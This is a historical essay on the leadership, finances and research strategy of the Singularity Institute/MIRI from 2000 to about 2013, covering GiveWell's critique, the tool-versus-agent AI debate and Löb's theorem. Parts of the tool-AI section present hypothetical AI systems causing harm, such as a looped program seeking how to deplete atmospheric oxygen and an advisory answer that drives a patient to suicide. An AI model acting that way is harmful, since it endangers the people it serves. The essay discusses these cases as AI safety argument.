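# MIRI's Leadership from the Singularity Institute to Nate Soares, 2000–2015

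## From Yudkowsky's founding to Vassar's presidency, 2000–2011

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. From its founding in 2000 until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, usually shortened to Singularity Institute. "Singularity" meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. For most of this time the institute was so small that whoever ran it could change what nearly everyone there did. As its leaders changed, it went from programming project to conference organiser to mathematics group.

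In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend MIRI to donors. Four years later Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, made its first grant to the institute. An obvious explanation is that the institute's turn to mathematics in 2013 won the critics over. Testing this requires knowing what the institute produced under its earlier leaders and who was already funding it.

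Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine at least as capable as humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Friendly AI is the term Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main founder, used for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. Researchers now usually use the term "AI alignment" for the problem of building one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated friendliness as a design problem. He argued that an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's and that some of the differences would depend on its builders' choices, so they had to work out which architecture would produce a benevolent mind.

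### The founding and Yudkowsky's change of mind

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, published *The Plan to Singularity*. When he announced it on a mailing list, he described a plan in which open-source AI development would spark an AI industry and lead to the singularity (Yudkowsky, 2000). The target date was 2010, and an appendix explained why 2005 would be better.

Seven months later Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. The better date for the founding is 27 July 2000, which the institute's own About page gave as the date of incorporation, though some accounts say 22 July. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that cites original documents, quotes that page alongside the tax return for 2000, which confirms the month.

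The founders meant to build a superintelligence themselves. When a correspondent asked that year whether the group was exercising a belief system, Yudkowsky replied, in a message that Atkins quoted, "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins signed as director and Yudkowsky as research fellow. In *Research Fellowship rules?*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected to hold the fellowship at least until the institute could start a coding project with several programmers, which he thought would not be for a while. When the institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that could understand and modify itself and so improve itself repeatedly.

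The institute's only software from these years was Flare, a programming language it formally began developing in July 2001 and cancelled in 2003. Staff said years later that Flare could have taken off, but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve.

Yudkowsky was also abandoning a much larger assumption, that greater intelligence brings better morals. The original hurry rested on this belief. If it were true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good without anyone having to make it so, and it would be best to build one quickly. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky concluded at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. On that view, building one quickly could be a disaster.

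The institute's shift toward Friendly AI was less clean than the switch in about 2003 that people usually describe. Its tax return for 2000, presumably filed in 2001, already gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001. By 2004 the order of work had clearly changed, so that theory had to come before code. In a bulletin that May, the institute committed to starting no project that might endanger humanity's survival until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

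Yudkowsky had the central job at the institute, and everyone else's job was to support it. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The division of labour implied here, with Yudkowsky researching and writing while somebody else managed, lasted for the rest of the decade. The plan to recruit through a book also helps explain why an AI organisation put so much effort into teaching people to think. That plan probably turned into the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. Yudkowsky finished them in April 2009 and started the forum LessWrong that year, with the essays as its first material.

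### Emerson's term, 2004–2009

The institute announced Tyler Emerson, whose field was nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising, as its executive director on 4 March 2004. It was still a very small organization. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) sought donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and had one pledge, of $2,000. The largest gift that March and April was $7,000, and five monthly donors gave a combined $280 a month.

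The same bulletin described an upcoming project to produce the world's first AGI. The project had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky, and a theoretical framework that the bulletin called close to completion. Seven years later, staff still described their work as groundwork for such a project.

Emerson did much better at finding money and an audience. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and a notice Emerson sent that August about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* carried a Palo Alto address. That December Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000. By the following February other donors had given enough to claim the whole amount, and Thiel had joined the board of advisors. In May 2006 the institute, with Thiel and Kurzweil, held the first Singularity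 Summit, a public conference on the future of technology, at Stanford University.

*SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011) is the best account of what this did to the finances. Reinhart, an outsider, went through the institute's tax filings before deciding whether to donate. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000 and two other people gave a combined $198,000, which made up most of the institute's public support for the year. The institute, which had counted $10 monthly gifts in 2004, now depended on a few wealthy individuals. The Summit cost about $100,000 in 2007 and was free to attend until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and take sponsors.

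Ben Goertzel's role at the institute is disputed. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build AGI, became director of research in 2007, the year the institute rewrote its formal mission to include fostering a research community around AGI. The next year, a grant from the institute and a donation of code from the company Novamente launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and a Google programme paid for 11 interns to work on it. People on the institute's side later said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from it and had long opposed its ideas. They blamed Emerson for the appointment, which was meant to answer complaints about Yudkowsky's lack of academic credentials. Timelines partly supports their account, since it limits Goertzel's work at the institute to OpenCog. Goertzel seems never to have directed Yudkowsky's research. He stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and the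 institute had lost interest in OpenCog, and that October published an essay rejecting what its title called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea".

### What Vassar planned and what followed

Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar took over with the title of president. Vassar had degrees in business and biochemistry, had supported the institute since its founding, and left a music-licensing company to take the job. In *Introducing Myself*, a post on MIRI's blog that February, he said he wanted to build on the Summit and increase the institute's research, with particular attention to publishing it and telling supporters about its progress. He also promised a software tool for combining people's judgements about future technologies, a study of expert opinion on when advanced AI would arrive and how risky it would be, and more grants to outside scholars.

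The 2009 Summit, held in New York, was larger than the previous one, and the 2010 Summit brought in more money than it cost.

Publication also picked up from almost nothing. Reinhart's admittedly incomplete list of milestones has no research papers for 2006 to 2008, but five papers and five talks for 2009. Those numbers need some discounting, because four of the papers went to two conferences on computing and philosophy, four of the talks took place at the institute's own Summit, and some of the work must have been under way before Vassar arrived. Still, for the first time, several people other than Yudkowsky were writing papers, including Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon and Peter de Blanc.

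Work on the software tool had begun under Emerson, and it appeared as a website called The Uncertain Future, which reached a test version in December 2009. Timelines doesn't list the survey of experts or the new grants to outside scholars during Vassar's presidency. This is weak evidence that they didn't happen, because a chronology can easily miss a small grant or an unfinished study. In 2011, Reinhart was still asking the institute to tell supporters more about what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on.

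The largest new programme, which the February post had not mentioned, was Visiting Fellows. Set up in 2009, it brought in students and other promising people for a few months at a time, many of them readers of LessWrong. The fellows lived together and worked on current topics, which by early 2011 were modelling friendliness, decision theory, and what the apparent absence of alien civilisations implies about humanity's chances of settling space. At about $15,000 a month, the programme accounted for more than a third of the institute's spending, though staff said that donations from people it had brought in had almost covered the cost.

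Vassar's interests were also wider than AI. In 2010 the institute expanded its formal mission to include otherwise improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2011 Vassar was working on a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on popular and poorly understood subjects such as diet. One colleague understood that it would also employ young scientists full time to run experiments, free of teaching and grant applications. The group was meant to be useful in itself and to show that skill at making sense of the world exists. If the institute's people had that skill, outsiders would have a reason to trust them on AI, where nobody could yet check their work. The argument is reasonable enough, but a nutrition panel is a very indirect way to pursue Friendly AI, and several commenters on Reinhart's post could not see what it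 had to do with the institute's mission.

### The theft of 2009

In November 2009, nine months into Vassar's presidency, the institute found that someone had been stealing from it. It lost $118,803, about 19% of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. Amy Willey, who had started as an intern in September, uncovered the theft. The institute made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April.

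Vassar wrote to supporters about the loss in December, and the institute reported the sum on its 2009 tax return. There it blamed a contractor, but its later statements refer to two former employees. The institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. In 2012 it won judgments for the full amount, of which it had by then recovered several thousand dollars.

Under Reinhart's post, a commenter who knew the institute's affairs explained that board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time and went through the transactions at each monthly meeting. Most of the board had also turned over. It now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, so most of the people watching the accounts had their own donations in them. These measures were sensible, but very basic for an organisation that had been taking tax-deductible donations since 2001. Another commenter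 found it embarrassing that a group devoted to protecting humanity from catastrophe had failed to protect itself from one of the most ordinary risks an organisation faces.

### The GiveWell interview of February 2011

In the 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky described a conversation with Vassar and agreed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky interviewed some of the staff in February 2011, and the notes give the fullest picture of the organisation in these years.

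According to figures Karnofsky recorded, the institute spent around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. Three people on the Fellows programme received $1,500 a month plus room and board, and the others received only room and board. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between 36% and 50%.

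Reinhart, who had expected a broad base of small donors, was surprised by how much the institute relied on large ones. Reinhart also noted that its reserves would not cover a year of spending, but judged the finances sound and decided to give. Over the winter of 2010–11 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who had given the $7,000 in 2004, had offered to match gifts up to $125,000. This suggested a wider base, but they too were rich individuals who already believed in the cause. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn and Evans among the donors who have each given at least $500,000 over the organisation's history.

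Most of the conversation was about whether the institute had the right people. Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival and that a Friendly one would be enormously valuable, but doubted whether this group could do anything about it. Karnofsky thought that if its members had rare insight, they should have been able to turn some of it into achievements that outsiders could recognise, but saw few. The institute had no patents or commercial products, and its publications were in philosophy, which seemed of questionable relevance.

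The staff answered that they had often changed direction, as with Flare, and so had little finished work to show. Karnofsky sympathised, but preferred to wait for the achievements. The staff also argued that knowledge that helped people build AGI might help them build an unfriendly one first, so the institute had reason to keep its best technical ideas to itself. Karnofsky thought it could publish or sell work in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, and would learn something about its own competence by trying. The discussion ended there. The staff had a point about the danger, but donors would struggle to distinguish an organisation with important results it could not safely publish from one with no results.

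Some supporters argued that even a minute chance of saving the world justified a donation. Karnofsky and the staff both rejected this argument. Karnofsky called it "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward.

The interview is limited as evidence because the main speaker was Jasen Murray, who ran the Fellows programme, and Karnofsky's record does not show Vassar or Yudkowsky taking part. Murray and Willey corrected some points afterwards, and both sides treated the financial figures as rough. When asked in February 2011 whether more money would lead to more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for additional money. In a January 2012 comment on the earlier GiveWell post, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's representatives had since implied that they could use more funds, but had shown no interest in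 specifying how. He returned to the subject that May in a much longer public criticism.

### Vassar's departure

The Fellows programme ended in its existing form at the end of March 2011, and a summer "Rationality Boot Camp" replaced it. After the summer, Murray resigned to pursue a business opportunity, as Luke Muehlhauser recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern that April, became executive director in November. Vassar remained president until January 2012, according to a biographical note on the website Edge.

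Vassar left for MetaMed, a new company that reviewed the medical literature for individual patients. A review cost $25,000, and a personalised study could cost a few hundred thousand. The idea closely resembles the Persistent Problems Group. Careful people would read a confused body of research, partly to help patients and partly to prove that reasoning works. Some of the institute's main backers also supported MetaMed. Timelines quotes a *Harper's* report that Tallinn helped to found the company and that Thiel put in $500,000, twice what Thiel had given the institute in the year before the GiveWell interview.

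## Muehlhauser's reorganisation and GiveWell's criticism, 2011–2012

Luke Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over from Vassar. He had gone from intern to research fellow only in September 2011, and the institute announced his appointment as executive director on 7 November.

Muehlhauser's term began in 2011. Anissimov (2011), in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, told supporters on 11 December that Vassar had moved on since the October Summit and that Muehlhauser was in charge. People often date the term from 2012. When Muehlhauser left in May 2015, for example, Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, praised him for leading MIRI "for the past three years". The confusion probably comes from Vassar, who kept the title of president until January 2012 but seems to have given up the work some weeks earlier.

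The institute then had seven staff including Muehlhauser, about $500,000 in the bank and a payroll of about $350,000 a year. The 2011 Summit had just brought in over $300,000, a third of it from Tallinn.

### Basic management

As an intern, Muehlhauser had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate to the institute, because he could see it from the inside. As director, he approached nearly every problem by reading what experts said about it, asking people who had already solved it and cared about the mission, and doing what they told him. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Much of what he introduced was standard advice from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

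In May 2012 he published a list of what had changed since the previous September, when he and Louie Helm, the new director of development, joined the staff. These were the main items:

| Area | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan with contributions from all staff and the board's approval |
| Donors | No working database | A comprehensive database |
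| Spending | Almost no tracking by project | Detailed tracking of major projects, with a summary for the board |
| Supervision | Little direct management and no work logs | Regular meetings with each staff member, and logs that everyone shared with Muehlhauser |
| Reporting | Very little news for supporters | Monthly progress reports and three public question-and-answer sessions |
| Division of labour | Staff did nearly everything themselves | Remote collaborators did most of the work |
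| Accounts | Staff ignored their accountant's recommendations | Consultants were advising on bookkeeping, and three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts |
| Research | Very few peer-reviewed papers | More papers due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

Muehlhauser's own verdict was that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

The change was less abrupt than the list suggests. The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan opens with a letter from Vassar as president, so at least some of that work was done under the previous leadership. Muehlhauser also credited Willey with starting monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December. But the pace clearly picked up. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), the first of the monthly reports, describes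 a finished donor database, personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors and a new treasurer from outside the staff.

The research entry deserves more caution. Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in progress and planned to put in only 5–20% of the hours on each, with remote researchers doing the rest. When a commenter asked why an unproven researcher should have so much support, he replied that some people liked his earlier papers and thought the topic the most important in the world. He said most of his papers summarised and clarified other people's ideas. The institute would have to hire someone else to produce new results in decision theory or Friendly AI, and the people it approached kept refusing, including two in the previous three weeks. It did hire the philosopher Rachael Briggs, on contract, to write up timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how an agent should choose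 when others can predict its choices. Muehlhauser considered the theory the institute's major public technical breakthrough, but nobody had explained it in the format academic researchers expected.

The institute's staff thought that doing both AI research and rationality training confused people about its purpose, so Anna Salamon and Yudkowsky planned a separate organisation for the training. By May 2012 it was called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In July the institute compared its progress with its plan in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), and one reader welcomed the result as a happy ending to one phase of its history.

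### Tool AI and agent AI

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky gave little weight to his own opinions about AI and concentrated on the institute's people. He then began to argue about the ideas. In May 2011 he discussed them by phone with Jaan Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email until late June. They published the whole exchange that July (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

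Tallinn estimated a double-digit percentage chance that humanity would die in an AGI disaster, and compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what happened.

Karnofsky's main contribution was what he called the "Google Maps AGI". This hypothetical program takes a goal from its user, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes against the goal, and reports the best action. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which step was dangerous, since none of them required the machine to act in the world.

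Tallinn picked the prediction step, which he later called a rug with all the potential problems underneath. He also pointed out that someone could easily add a short program that kept asking for the best action and then carried it out. His example was a loop that asked what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Developers would also be tempted to ask the program how to improve its own code, particularly if they had competitors.

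Karnofsky replied that Friendliness research would not help much in either of the likely cases. A greedy owner of the AI would ignore the research and ask for superweapons, while a well-meaning owner who accepted oversight from other people would be safe without it.

By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky had found where they differed. As Tallinn saw it, Karnofsky's position required him to be almost certain that the first AGI would be of this type, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another type. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but was close enough for now. He thought it most likely that more limited AI would make the institute's work irrelevant before anyone built an AGI.

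Karnofsky developed these arguments in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. GiveWell endorsed the conclusion, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. He had three main objections to the institute's view of AI.

The first was that a supposedly Friendly AGI would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute built one, wrote a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. The programmers might have specified their values wrongly, or specified them correctly without foreseeing the consequences. Even with the right goals, the machine might have a mistaken model of the world that nobody noticed until it had made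 large changes. Complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way, and this one would allow no trial run.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. Both a "tool" and an "agent" calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool only shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another, and the program has no motive to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought practically all software could work like this, so people should expect AGI to do so too. A tool-AGI could also help them design and test safe goals for a later agent. But the institute's writings assumed that an AGI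 would be an agent. He argued that the institute might be making a disaster more likely by encouraging people to build one.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific, because its theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. He expected specialised programs to improve first, until they had either changed the world beyond recognition or made it easy to produce better theory. He also argued that programmers tended to call a program intelligent when it did what they wanted, so building a successful AGI might also make it friendly. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

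Yudkowsky answered the point about tools himself. He argued that the safety of a program meant to "just make suggestions" depends on the mathematics inside it, not on how safe the description sounds in English. No program can examine every possible action, so a very capable planner would have to invent ways of searching, as human researchers do. People would often have to trust its answers without being able to check them, for example if it recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer.

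Yudkowsky argued that making the program explain itself could cause new problems. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program accurately predicts that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient commits suicide on hearing this, so the answer itself gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone building a tool-AGI would need much the same experts as someone building an agent.

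He also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software, noting that cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without human approval. He did not think the institute had been negligent in failing to discuss tool AI, because earlier thinkers about AI had not seen it as the obvious answer.

Muehlhauser (2012) gave his full response in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but thought that failing to attempt it would be worse. He argued that even if the first six teams were careful and built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents would be more powerful. On the third objection, he said the institute wanted to train experts who could judge which research would stay relevant. Its value therefore did not depend on one forecast, but only on the assumptions that machines would eventually do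 most tasks, that they might not do what people wanted, and that people could improve the odds by starting work now.

This is a good case for somebody to work on AI risk, but a weaker one for funding this group. Karnofsky made a similar point in the discussion that followed, saying that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team had to be.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also argued over AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested a way to make a safe tool out of it. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining a huge number of possible programs, and that nobody could tell what in those programs stood for people or anything else a user might ask about. The exchange ended with Karnofsky's reply that developers of ordinary software had repeatedly solved such problems by building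 good interfaces.

Later developments in AI have supported part of each side's case. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected. Companies then turned them into agents, as Tallinn and Muehlhauser had feared.

### Complaints about the organisation

Karnofsky's other complaints would have applied even if the institute had been right about AI. He thought that anyone with such important claims and good arguments should have won better endorsements. Thiel and Kurzweil were usually cited as supporters, but he had seen no public statement in which either endorsed the institute's specific views, and he suspected that both men disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser largely conceded this and said the institute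 had not tried very hard to get endorsements, but he pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work.

Karnofsky also repeated his complaint from the interview that the institute had done little to test its own competence, for instance by developing commercial products. He welcomed the new plan and monthly reports, but found targets like "publish more papers" too vague to measure the institute by. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, but thought commercial products would distract it from its main work. He also said it was hard to get quick feedback on forecasts about events 30 years away.

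These gaps bothered Karnofsky more because people at the institute seemed to believe they were unusually rational and were about to start teaching rationality to others. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, but thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play. Muehlhauser answered that rationality only weakly predicts success. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that the leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

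That admission was awkward. One LessWrong commenter asked whether people who had missed the basics of management might also be missing the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another, who had worked with several charities, said that new ones often take years to become competent. By that standard the institute's record looks ordinary, which is some defence, but its supporters claimed its people were exceptional.

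Karnofsky also complained that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory, including LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. Muehlhauser replied that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough brilliant mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build a movement first to get either. Karnofsky's last complaint was the 2009 theft, which he considered a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

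### Whether the reforms needed money

Muehlhauser's list of improvements started an unusually public argument with Yudkowsky, who commented that the changes could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed. He said the donor database, strategic plan, progress reports, work logs and closer watch on the bank accounts had cost very little. The new website, better bookkeeping and research papers, he said, had cost less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as Goertzel's AGI work or apartments for visiting fellows. He blamed a lack of rationality and said that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying".

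Yudkowsky then explained what he had meant, writing, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this." He had hoped others would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. Donors had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director.

Others remembered plenty of effort under the earlier managers. One commenter estimated that staff had spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on strategy documents they never finished, and said that the Visiting Fellows programme had partly aimed to find better managers. Another doubted that the programme had this aim, because its internal scoring system gave points for conference papers and popularity on LessWrong but none for improving the organisation. Ignorance of the standard advice does not fully explain the organisation's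 problems either, since Yudkowsky had apparently read *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* in 2000.

Muehlhauser was right that the reforms themselves cost little. Yudkowsky's explanation is still plausible, because the institute had to survive and be able to pay a salary before it could find someone to carry them out. Both men agreed that the institute now needed more money.

### What would change Karnofsky's mind

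Karnofsky again rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He thought a rough guess that a donation would do enormous good was poor evidence, so donors should adjust it heavily towards what donations usually achieve. Muehlhauser replied that the institute did not think its chance of having a large impact was tiny.

Karnofsky also didn't think that the lack of anyone else doing the work was a reason for donors to support the institute. They could put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account for later charitable gifts, and wait for a better option. He thought this would also give the institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser argued that reforming the institute would probably be easier than starting again, since it already had donors, staff and experience.

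Karnofsky said he might change his mind if the institute answered his objections clearly or had more impressive achievements or endorsements. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and Muehlhauser submitted about 14,000. Karnofsky already had a generally good impression of Muehlhauser and Helm, and said he would not be surprised to see some improvement in the coming years.

More mathematical research would have met Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time, and good enough results might have counted as an achievement. But it would not have answered his objections about AI, because he thought Friendliness theory would most likely be irrelevant and might even do harm.

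## The new name and the turn to mathematics, 2013–2014

MIRI's turn to research began in mid-2012, when Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on new technology, offered to take over the Singularity Summit conference. The institute began negotiating and provisionally decided to do less public outreach. Muehlhauser explained in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through.

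Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky that the institute needed to build a movement before it could assemble a proper research team. By the end of 2012 he thought the movement was large enough, and in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) he announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The turn to research fit this plan, although it could look like a response to Karnofsky's essay, which appeared at about the same time.

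The sale closed that month, and the institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". CFAR had already taken over the rationality training and was about to run its own fundraiser. That left the institute with only research and a small role in the Summit.

As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. It announced its new name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Researchers it had consulted said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and warned that an organisation's activities can change. The new name suited the institute's change of direction, but the sale would have required a new name anyway.

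### The April 2013 strategy

Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) committed itself to less public outreach and more Friendly AI mathematics. It was unclear whether further outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was also expanding its outreach, a new centre was starting at Cambridge, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

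MIRI divided its own research into three kinds:

- **Expository research** explains ideas that specialists have already worked out but have shared only in conversation or on old mailing lists.
- **Strategic research** asks how technology will develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. One example is a study of how well experts predict AI.
- **Technical research**, which MIRI called Friendly AI research, deals with the design of an AI that can improve itself and still keep humane values.

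Some technical problems were still philosophical, meaning that nobody could state them precisely. One was how to work out what people would value if they knew more and thought more clearly. MIRI hoped to turn such problems into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done for the concept of information in 1948, but it began with problems that were already mathematical.

MIRI saw less need for new expository work because the philosopher Nick Bostrom of FHI was finishing *Superintelligence*, a book on the whole subject. Good strategic research was valuable, but few people could do it, and academics often rejected its assumptions. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

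In practice, MIRI's other activities shrank but did not stop. MIRI published 16 interviews with experts in the second half of 2013, and it paid Yudkowsky his salary while he wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel about clear thinking. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first found MIRI or its circle, the most common answer was the novel.

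### Where Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky differed

The two men supported the same strategy for different reasons, which they explained at a meeting with Karnofsky in October 2013. In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that civilisation was not dealing with Friendly AI, so MIRI had to "just go do it". He had little hope of making a careless AGI project's machine safe by handing over a set of results 30 years later, because the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning. He therefore wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves, more than people who would influence others.

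Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would do the technical work, but he also had other reasons for turning to mathematics. He thought it attracted more capable people than strategic research did, and he hoped to get them thinking about strategy too. Mathematical work also got more attention from academics, and other organisations had taken over much of what MIRI used to do.

He also expected that trying to build AI systems would teach him things about strategy that nobody could work out from "a philosopher's chair". For example, an AI whose values were almost right might be worse than one that cared only about making paperclips, because it might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Muehlhauser wanted to know how many such designs lay close to a Friendly one, and how much extra work it would take to avoid them.

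They also disagreed about whether MIRI should build a Friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky usually assumed that MIRI or something very like it would. Muehlhauser hoped this would be unnecessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of building AI first. They compromised when they revised the bylaws in early 2013. The new mission, quoted in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013), began with research, raising awareness and giving advice, and allowed MIRI to build a Friendly AI only "as necessary".

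In a 2025 LessWrong debate, critics argued that this plan to win a race to Friendly AI was a mistake even given what people knew in 2013, because a small team would meet safety problems it could not recognise. MIRI has also moved far from the plan. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it turned towards policy and towards outreach, which it had cut in 2013. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, now reject such races altogether. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website for their 2025 book, they argue that it makes no difference whether well-meaning people build superintelligence first, since nobody knows how to give it the right preferences. These are objections to building such an AI, but Muehlhauser's case for the mathematics did not depend on MIRI building one.

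### An example: Löb's theorem

An AI that rewrites its own code is in effect building a successor, and it should do this only if it has good reason to think the successor will keep its goals. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff called agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents", because each one repeats the pattern of the last.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule using T. It cannot check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs to accept the general principle that any action T proves safe is safe. This principle seems harmless because the agent already relies on T for its own decisions.

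Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules it out. It applies to any system T that includes basic arithmetic and can reason about its own proofs. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. With □P standing for "T proves P":

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The proof uses a statement S that refers to itself. S says "if T proves S, then P".

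1. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves S". Combining this with S gives P.
2. T can follow the argument in step 1, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is S itself.
4. T has now proved S, so by step 1 it proves P.

P can be any statement, including 1 = 2, so a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. For the agent, this means that if T contained the general principle about safe actions, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

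The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that system reliable. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Yudkowsky did not think the obstacle was a major barrier to AI. At the October meeting he said it might have a simple solution, or might never come up in a real machine. He valued it because, unlike most other questions about how an AI should reason about itself, it was "crisp and mathy" enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt, one of the critics there, had heard him say this several times and still thought he meant that the obstacle was small but real.

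### The workshops

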